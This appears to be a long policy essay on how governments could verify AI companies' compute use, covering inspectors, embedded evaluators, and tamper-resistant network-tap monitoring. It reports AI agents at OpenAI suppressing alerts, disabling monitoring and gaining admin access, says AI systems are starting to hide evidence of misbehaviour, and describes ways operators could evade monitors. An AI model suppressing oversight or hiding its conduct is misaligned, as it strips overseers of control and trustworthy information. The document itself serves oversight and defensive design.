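Trump opposed AI regulation in a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports differ on which kind. Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* has "globalist" instead of "robust", as does a Fox News post reproduced in Ta Nea's *Τραμπ κατά διεθνών περιορισμών στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). "Globalist" fits the occasion better, since Trump was about to discuss AI with Xi Jinping.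 If that wording is right, the speech is bad news for verification between states but offers little evidence of how Washington will treat American companies.

The federal government has also moved towards tighter oversight. The Justice Department now has a task force to organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI, though its mandate also includes promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm.

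### Sites abroad and foreign operators

A company could also escape a regulator by putting its machines in another country. Whether that works depends partly on who runs the machines, because a state can claim jurisdiction over what its own companies do abroad.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much of the world's capacity each claim covers. They searched for projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find public sources and checking the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned datacenter projects outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion. They recorded each project's operator where they could, and used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

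| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company of the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

The American share of investment rises to 56% for projects with a reported AI use. Richardson and colleagues combined their main result, that American companies run 48% of the capacity abroad, with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is on American soil. On these figures, American law might reach about 76% of the world's capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

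That figure is rough. It counts every unidentified operator as not American. Among identified operators, American ones account for about 75% of investment. If the same share held for the unidentified ones, the total would be nearer 89%. But China reports little about its datacenters, which biases the estimate upward. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

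An American company that builds in Norway or Chile remains under American jurisdiction, so location threatens US oversight less than it first appears to. The host countries are more exposed, because another government may have a competing legal claim over the company that runs a "sovereign" datacenter. Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. Their study records where companies build but not why, so it does not show that any of them moved to avoid oversight.

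Regulators' legal hold over operators also depends on the government's willingness to use it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation that the next administration declined to enforce and moved to rescind.

### An operator with much stronger AI

The most speculative worry is that an operator will have far better AI than its regulator can use. Such AI could find loopholes, predict which records an auditor will ask for, or forge logs that pass a spot check. AI companies do aim to build powerful internal systems. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and Amodei's statement that Claude already plays an active part in designing its successor.

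AI agents have already shown some of the abilities an operator would need to deceive a regulator. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. These agents acted against their own developer, but an operator could presumably use the same abilities against a regulator.

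The size of the gap depends on how long companies hold back their best models, because a regulator can use any model that is on sale. A large gap would also be a problem for technical verification, because AI that can disable a company's monitoring software might also disable a government's. This forecast therefore supports monitoring less than its proponents might hope.

### Which losses can be undone

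*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways that governments could lose the option of restraining AI and rates how reversible each one is. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates halting frontier AI development.

Barnett rates corporate influence and weak enforcement as reversible. An election can change both, and events in 2026 give some support for that. Society's dependence on AI and the spread of chips to places nobody tracks would be difficult to reverse. Progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. A few years of weak enforcement could therefore do permanent damage, even if strong enforcement returned.

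Algorithmic progress may weaken regulators' hold over operators by reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a model that needs 20,000 chips to train today would need about 6,700 in a year and 2,200 in two years, for a training run of the same length. Both figures are below the roughly 10,000 H100s that satellites can reliably detect. Regulators would have more and more places to check, even if they kept all their legal powers.

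Barnett writes mainly about an international agreement, but argues that a state needs much the same monitoring to steer AI training within its own borders. Barnett acknowledges that the argument is weaker for a government that accepts less assurance, such as one that relies on liability and company reports.

### Can a weak regulator install a monitor?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies declared in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

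The signatories described tools that nobody has built, rather than powers that governments have lost. They blamed competition, which puts any company or country that slows down alone at a disadvantage. Their statement supports developing verification, but it is poor evidence that states are in decline.

Even if states are in decline, technical verification may not solve the problem, because a state too weak to make a company report honestly may also be too weak to make it accept a monitor. The company could refuse the equipment, lobby against it or unplug it.

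This objection is right about a regulator that lacks power but mostly wrong about one that lacks information, which is the weakness with the best evidence behind it. A false report can go undetected for years, but a regulator knows immediately when a company refuses to install a meter. If the chance of being caught is 5%, deterring a secret training run worth $1 billion takes a penalty above $20 billion. If the company has to refuse a monitor openly, that chance is close to 100%, so a penalty just above $1 billion is enough. That is still far more than the American AI statutes allow, so the regulator would need a stronger sanction, such as withdrawing a licence. But it could enforce a duty to accept monitoring with much less power than it needs to deter a well-hidden false report.

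For a regulator that really is losing power, advocates have three replies.

Regulators should get the equipment installed while they still have power over operators. Barnett recommends acting soon, when preserving the option costs relatively little. California attorney general Rob Bonta used such leverage in 2025, when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring only with a binding agreement on security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The break-in still happened the following year, and the state had to ask OpenAI what had happened. The state would have used its leverage better by obtaining a source of information that did not depend on the company.

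However, installed equipment does not stay in place on its own. Operators replace chips every few years, sensors fail, and a later government can repeal the requirement, much as Colorado replaced its law. But if equipment is installed early, an operator that wants to avoid oversight has to remove it in plain view or lobby for permission to remove it, instead of simply not reporting. That may preserve oversight for a few more years, if anyone is still prepared to object. The equipment still needs the further research that Baker and colleagues call for, though, and regulators may lose the power to have it installed before it is ready.

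**Someone else could apply the pressure.** Chip suppliers have the most leverage. Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold, because production is so concentrated. A supplier could make monitoring a condition of sale, but it has little commercial reason to impose that on its best customers, so a government would probably have to require it. This reply then works if the supplier's government is stronger than the operator's. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, could in principle insist on terms that Washington would not. Even then, an operator with 20,000 chips already installed could run them for years without buying more.

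Customers and insurers are weaker substitutes for regulators. A bank or a ministry that rents computers can demand evidence of how the operator uses them, but Northfield's only customer is a model developer, which might want the forbidden training itself. Insurers care about losses they would have to pay for, and a secret training run may not lead to a claim. Foreign governments can do more, particularly about sites on their own territory, but they have much less influence over the roughly half of the world's capacity that is in the United States.

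**Monitoring could produce evidence that others besides the regulator can act on.** Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and raised the alarm, and within four months California had sued, a coalition of states had demanded answers, and members of Congress had proposed a shutdown power. None of them had been watching OpenAI's machines. A hidden training run may have no victim to raise the alarm, but monitoring could alert others if it produced records that a court, an investor or another government could check without trusting the operator.

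This is the most persuasive of the three replies, because in 2026 outsiders did respond once they had something to respond to. It still depends on who receives the records. If Northfield's power readings went only to an agency that had come to depend on Northfield, the agency could file them and do nothing. Sending them to several bodies independent of one another would make them harder to ignore, but would also give more people access to information that operators have legitimate reasons to keep secret.

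## The case for placing inspectors inside companies and datacenters

Most of the records that a court or regulator would need already exist on the companies' computers, and one way to get them is to send in inspectors. Inspectors mainly need passwords and a legal right to use them, while verification equipment that can resist tampering by a determined operator may take years of research.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, sets out the most ambitious proposal, called "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies to check that neither side was breaking an agreement to slow down. According to the essay, a government could also quickly impose the same inspections at home after a political shock. Domestic inspections should be easier, because a government can make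 them a condition of a licence and prosecute companies that obstruct them.

### How whole-lab inspection would work

Inspectors would start by working among the staff at offices and datacenters, examining the hardware and asking people about their work. At Northfield, they could count the 20,000 chips and ask the technicians why so many had stood idle.

Inspectors could also read, but not change, the company's internal messages, work logs, code and telemetry (measurements of what the chips are doing). AI Frontiers compares this access to that of a chief information security officer, but without the power to operate anything. It would require little new software because companies already log their experiments and jobs to keep track of compute. According to the essay, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data.

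No team could read all the records, so AI agents would search them and pass anything suspicious to a person. Under the essay's proposal, inspectors could use either the company's own agents or outside agents they trust. Outside agents look much safer, because OpenAI's internal agents have proved able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Inspectors would have to be at both Northfield and the model developer. Northfield's systems record which customer used which chips and for how long, but the model developer has the code and messages that explain a job. Northfield's accounts could also reveal things that sensors at the declared site would miss, such as rent for the warehouse that holds the other 5,000 chips.

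### Rules that people can check

Inspectors have their clearest advantage over equipment when a rule depends on what a model is used for, like Amodei's proposal to keep a new model from working on its successor for 60 to 90 days. A power meter cannot distinguish a model helping to design its successor from one fixing payroll software, but an inspector who reads researchers' messages to their colleagues often can.

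The essay considers rules of this kind. To restrict AI systems that do AI research on their own, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether each was meant to make models more capable. They could also enforce a limit on how long agents work unsupervised, monitor how much compute goes to internal inference, and make sure no AI system starts a training run or approves a release by itself.

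Governments might also limit post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. Inspectors would test a model before and after this stage and examine which skills the training data targeted. Safety training and narrow work in medicine could then continue while other kinds of post-training stopped. The essay adds that inspectors could confirm that a site is equipped only for inference, or that an emergency shutdown works.

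AI Frontiers considers it easy for people with this much access to detect a forbidden training run. That is probably right for a large pretraining run that hundreds of employees know about. Deciding which research counts as making models more capable would be harder, since the same technique can make a model both safer and more capable. The company's staff would also usually know more about the technique than the inspector.

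### The cost in secrecy

Companies would give up a great deal of secrecy. The essay argues that this is acceptable partly because the alternatives are not ready. A state could defeat any privacy-preserving method available soon, for example by faking workloads or extracting secret keys from chips. The essay also argues that companies have less secrecy to lose than they think, because researchers change employers, publish, and describe breakthroughs on the workplace messaging service Slack, and foreign spies can recruit insiders or break into networks.

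The argument about leaks is overstated, because a thief has to work for each secret, while an inspector with full access could see nearly all of them in a week. Secrecy is a smaller problem when a government inspects its own companies, because it can prosecute an inspector who leaks. A company could still reasonably worry about inspectors who later joined a competitor.

Outside evaluators also attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to its account for public AI models, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but called both incidents near misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive material closed even to most staff. These barriers protect secrets but make it harder for inspectors to compare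 what they have learned about two companies.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Nobody has tried whole-lab inspection, but two developers have begun to let outsiders in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The company had promised outside assessment in September and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

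According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will consider sharing it if a risk justifies doing so.

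Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

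OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, the day California sued the company, OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors". The blogger thezvi quotes their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
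| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

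Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack and only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

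None of the four assignments includes accounting for everything OpenAI ran on its chips. The assessors study how particular models and safeguards behave, so even favourable reports from all of them would not rule out an undeclared training run.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

The best evidence that access helps comes from an earlier METR assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post quoted by AP that this assessment was separate from the new embedded programme. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, benchmarks, headcount and AI use.

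METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which differed from the public one on how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

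The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public report was not false, so a law against false statements would not have revealed this.

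Outsiders still had to take much of METR's work on trust. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the company's reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026) argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

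Anthropic lists compute among the information that may be too commercially sensitive to publish. A published report on whether a company had obeyed a compute rule would therefore probably omit the figures readers needed. A regulator with its own right to see the evidence would not depend on what the company let an evaluator publish.

### Examiners that a company cannot choose

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. Nuclear inspection offers two more comparisons, one domestic and one international. The international one is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

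| Inspectors | Who appoints them | Who pays | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | METR took no payment for its earlier assessment | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI chose them | OpenAI supplies tools and compute | OpenAI, or the agreement expires |
| Examiners at large US national banks | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Banks, through compulsory fees | The regulator |
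| Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mostly licence holders, through compulsory fees | The regulator |
| IAEA inspectors | The agency, though a state can reject individuals | Member states | The state, if it is willing to expel them |

Domestic inspectors have the strongest position, and a government could give the same position to inspectors at its own AI companies. A bank cannot expel its examiners because it dislikes their findings, whereas North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002. If an AI company expelled its inspectors, the government could suspend the company's licence.

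Until a law requires inspection, AI companies can narrow inspectors' access or end it. Cancelling METR's passes would make headlines, so it is much easier for a company to promise employee-like access in September and then sign a set of short, limited agreements in November.

On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations asked the US Senate to make audits of AI models mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but warned that the companies decide how far those commitments go. Their letter covered models and their development and did not mention access to datacenters.

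The British committee reached a similar conclusion. It found that evaluators lack guaranteed access and that the government's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a separate regulator with legal powers to require independent checks and pause high-risk training.

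### Who pays the auditor

Auditors can lack independence even when audits are compulsory. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals under which the state would license private verification organisations and developers would typically choose and pay one of them. An organisation known to be strict could lose customers to a more lenient competitor. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire such organisations, and Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five of them.

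Who pays the inspectors may matter less than whether the developer can choose them. Banks and nuclear plants also pay for their own supervision, but they owe the fees whatever the inspectors find. When a bank can choose its regulator, the regulator has a reason to be lenient, because it could lose the bank's fees. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

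METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it does not need Anthropic's money. But it did accept free use of Anthropic's models for its analysis. It also needs companies to keep inviting it in, so it has some reason to avoid offending them.

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, suggests a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can recognise the ones who are too friendly to the companies they evaluate. Redactions on the scale of Anthropic's leave those scientists with much less evidence to judge.

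For checking compute use, having a regulator assign the auditors and charge every operator a fixed fee seems better than requiring liability insurance. Critics of paid auditors prefer insurance because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, but a secret training run may never lead to a claim.

### Whether staff will talk

Inspectors rely on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has made it less certain that employees will do so. According to the Associated Press, the company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

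The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers also said they feared the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

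The public evidence does not settle who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who see it dismiss the person assigned to deal with evaluators may well become more careful about what they tell evaluators.

OpenAI's new rules give Apollo less freedom to talk informally with employees. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive discussion. According to thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. This rule guards against publishing mistakes and gossip, but asking for confirmation also alerts OpenAI to what its staff have revealed.

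METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews. A law could go further by giving inspectors the right to question anyone alone and making it illegal to punish an employee for answering. Former employees told the British committee that contracts and financial incentives also discourage people from raising concerns. Legal protection could override a confidentiality clause, but it would do less for someone whose savings are in the company's shares.

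### When inspectors see what the company shows them

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators often get limited information and little time, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Whole-lab inspection addresses this by giving inspectors access to nearly everything at once, so the company no longer chooses which documents they see.

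The volume of work to inspect is then a problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Whether they can depends on what they are looking for. Suppose Northfield's customer disguises a forbidden training run as 1,000 routine jobs, and inspectors open 1% of all jobs at random. If they recognise every forbidden job they open, the chance that they miss the whole run is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance rises to 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A few expert inspectors may therefore achieve more than a large team that cannot read the code.

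Small teams have already found serious flaws. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. But inspectors would rely on some of the records that these monitoring systems produce. METR has warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argues that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their most critical security systems.

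The sampling calculation also assumes that the log lists every job. If Northfield left the run out and recorded the chips as idle, inspectors could open every entry without finding it. They might still catch it through a technician's remark or an electricity bill too high for idle chips. A large company would need many accomplices to keep its messages, accounts and staff consistent with a false log, but fewer if AI agents did most of the work. In that case, inspectors would need at least one measurement that Northfield had not produced, such as a reading from their own power meter.

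## The case for monitoring equipment that does not rely on the operator

A regulator with its own power meter could tell that Northfield's supposedly idle chips were drawing current, but not what they were computing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) shows that readings from current sensors on an NVIDIA H200 chip can confirm a declared workload if the verifier has a complete set of reference measurements. If the set has gaps, the method can fail without warning. Better evidence has to come from the data that passes into and out of the machines.

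*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a full system for capturing and checking that data. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote it as a working draft for agreements between rival states such as the United States and China. The equipment would go into existing datacenters and could in principle use parts already on sale, so installation should take weeks or months, whereas new chips take years. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and preferably under 1%.

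The system is meant to make every forward pass (one run of a model over its input) identifiable afterwards. Cankaya argues that coarser figures, such as the total computation in a training run, reveal little about whether an operator obeys most of the rules that governments might agree on. For example, if a rule bans using approved models for fraud, no total will reveal a breach. Northfield's licence only forbids training, so checking compliance with it requires much less detail.

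### Where the equipment goes

The main device is the network tap, which can monitor two kinds of datacenter traffic. The first passes between the site and the outside world, and includes users' questions, the model's answers, administrators' commands and files. The second, which is far larger in volume, passes among the chips as they work on a model together.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the datacenter's price. Taps on the internal links would cost about 0.2 to 1.5%, and would probably have to sample the traffic because there is too much to capture in full. Some of the internal links are copper, which is much harder to tap than optical fibre. Cankaya expects copper taps to need at least a year of work before anyone could manufacture them.

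Tapping the outside links is enough in principle, because an operator has to send instructions in and get results out, but a tap there does not observe the computation itself. If Northfield used its 3.4 million idle hours to train a secret model, the tap could reveal it only later, when Northfield tried to move the model off the site or serve its answers to anyone. To detect the training before then, the regulator would need the power meter or taps on the internal links.

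The boundary can also enclose smaller groups of machines. For inference, Cankaya suggests pods of a few hundred chips, with each pod able to run a model on its own. Training may need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the busiest internal links. The system therefore suits a site like Northfield's, which is allowed to run only inference, better than one that legally trains large models.

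### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user asks the model on Northfield's chips a question. In Cankaya's design, the capture stage runs all the time and treats this question like everything else on the cable:

1. The question enters a pod over an optical fibre and the answer leaves by the same link. The tap receives both as part of a stream of bytes that also includes file transfers, administrators' sessions and other users' traffic.
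2. The tap computes a hash of each group of packets. It cannot tell where one answer ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes travel out over another fibre, which a splitter divides so that Northfield and the regulator receive identical copies. Each notes when they arrive.
4. Northfield computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
5. Northfield keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which question and answer.

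The regulator now holds commitments to everything that crossed the cable but has read none of it. It can test them weeks or months later:

6. The regulator picks some hashes at random and sends the list into a sealed set of computers at Northfield's site. The link works in one direction only.
7. Northfield supplies the original traffic behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the settings under which the model ran.
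8. The sealed computers check that the traffic matches the hashes, put the question and answer back together and run the model again.
9. If the recomputed answer matches, software checks the work against the rules: whether it was inference, whether the model was an approved one, and whether the answer served a forbidden purpose.
10. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, they release a short result in a format that both parties settled in advance, such as the list of hashes with no problem found.

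The regulator never sees the question or the answer. If the software finds a violation, the result could point to the hashes of the suspicious records, and the parties would then follow their agreed procedure for an investigation.

A check can also break down before it produces a result. If Northfield cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed, because it alone was responsible for keeping the data. If the recomputed answer differs, Northfield may have run another model, given the wrong settings, or had a fault. If the computers produce different results from one another, nothing leaves the room and someone has to investigate the discrepancy, which raises the problem of false alarms.

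Because the operator keeps the original traffic, a regulator can recheck it later with better software. A cheat then has to get past both today's checks and those of a few years from now. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips at about 1,260 petabytes, which would need roughly €22.5 million of hard drives, or less than 1% of the cost of such a datacenter. Northfield, with a fifth as many chips, would need about €4.5 million. The volume estimate is deliberately high, since it assumes that the model sends each token (a word or piece of a word) in its own 200-byte package, but the cost covers only the drives, not spare copies or the machines to run them.

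A regulator that wanted to spy could recover very short messages from their hashes by hashing every likely phrase and looking for matches. According to the fingerprinting paper, one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens in a month. Putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over more traffic, is an easy remedy.

### Who has to trust what

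Northfield's regulator worries that Northfield will tamper with the monitoring equipment, and Northfield worries that the equipment will leak its customers' data or the model. A chip that both sides trusted would solve both problems, but Cankaya thinks the field should largely stop trying to build one for rival states.

It is difficult to prove that a chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon. This adds no components and is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. After three decades of attempts, specialists in nuclear arms control had built jointly trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

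The design instead lets each side use devices that only it trusts, and lets the other side check what those devices send.

| Component | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both | Both can inspect them, because they contain no computing parts |
| Network tap | Verifier | The operator receives a copy of all its output and recomputes the hashes |
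| Gateway that re-sends the tap's output | Operator | The verifier's device compares what it sent with what the gateway passed on |
| Control computers in the sealed room | Each party relies on its own | No result leaves unless the computers agree |
| AI chips that rerun the model | Neither | A control computer withholds the answer that they are supposed to reproduce |

Much depends on the splitter. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one passes into both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope. If either side still has doubts, it can replace the splitter and take the original to a laboratory.

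Even if the tap sends only correct hashes, it might leak extra information through their timing or through tiny variations in the light. The operator's gateway, in the third row, removes this hidden information by converting the light into an electrical signal and back, and by forwarding the hashes on its own schedule. The verifier's device receives a copy of the gateway's output, so the operator cannot use the gateway to change a hash.

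The sealed room is the hardest part to secure, because rerunning a large model takes complex chips. Cankaya proposes giving each party a small, simple control computer that supervises a powerful AI chip. The control computer sends the chip the question and the settings, then compares the chip's result with Northfield's recorded answer. A sabotaged chip could produce a wrong answer, but it could not fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer. Cankaya recommends at least three separate systems, one trusted by each party and one by a third party, with hardware and software from different suppliers so that they don't all share the same flaw. The systems might fit in three racks or fewer.

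Arms inspectors have used the same principle to confirm nuclear warheads. A sealed computer analyses a warhead's radiation and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail, so they learn nothing about the weapon's design. Checking a warhead is a narrow task, but the AI room has to run software that changes as the rules change. Some of that software would be AI agents that read the records and judge their purpose, and an operator might plant text in the records to mislead those agents.

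Keeping the tap simple also partly addresses the worry that an operator's AI could disable a government's monitors. The tap's logic would sit in fixed circuits, with no software for an intruder to rewrite. If the operator switched the tap off, the stream of hashes would be interrupted and the regulator would notice. To cheat undetected, the operator would have to make the tap produce false hashes that passed later checks. The sealed room runs software, so it is more exposed, but it has no open connection to the outside.

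### What exists so far

In the fingerprinting paper, Cankaya and four colleagues give the most detailed design for the device at the boundary, which they call the Secure Gateway Device. It hashes traffic and also removes places where an operator could hide an outgoing message. The sender can freely choose some of the administrative numbers in every packet and vary the packet's exact timing, so the device overwrites those numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

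Whoever picks the numbers used for overwriting could hide a message in them. The paper's solution is a coin-flip protocol in which the operator's machine and the verifier's machine each choose a random number and commit to it with a hash. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number. The machines do this in bulk beforehand so that it does not slow the traffic.

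Cankaya and colleagues simulated the device in Python rather than building it, and they say the design still needs empirical validation. The simulation processed about 39 megabits per second. Their worst-case estimate for 100,000 chips is about 40 gigabytes of outgoing traffic per second, some 8,000 times what the simulation handled.

Special-purpose hardware already does most of the individual jobs of monitoring at the required speeds. The paper calculates that a mid-range programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second using 13% of its capacity. Another team has built a device that cleans traffic on links of 100 gigabits per second. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, in a business where regulators expect some traders to hide what they do. Nobody has shown that the parts work together when both sides distrust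 each other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Two companies have started building verification systems or sites to test them. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is fitting out racks of H100 servers as a test site where people can attack verification tools. One aim, according to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, is to find out which combinations of tools survive and what they cost.

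These pilots matter more than usual because so much of the case rests on one person's work. Cankaya wrote or co-wrote the system overview, the fingerprinting paper, the feasibility note on taps, and the main studies of recomputation and side channels that the overview relies on. This is partly why the estimates fit together well. Cankaya is open about such limitations. The overview invites corrections from security experts and describes its account of possible attacks as under-developed.

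### Why it helps that a cheat has to stay hidden

Like Shavit, Cankaya assumes a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it can stay hidden. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed the idea.

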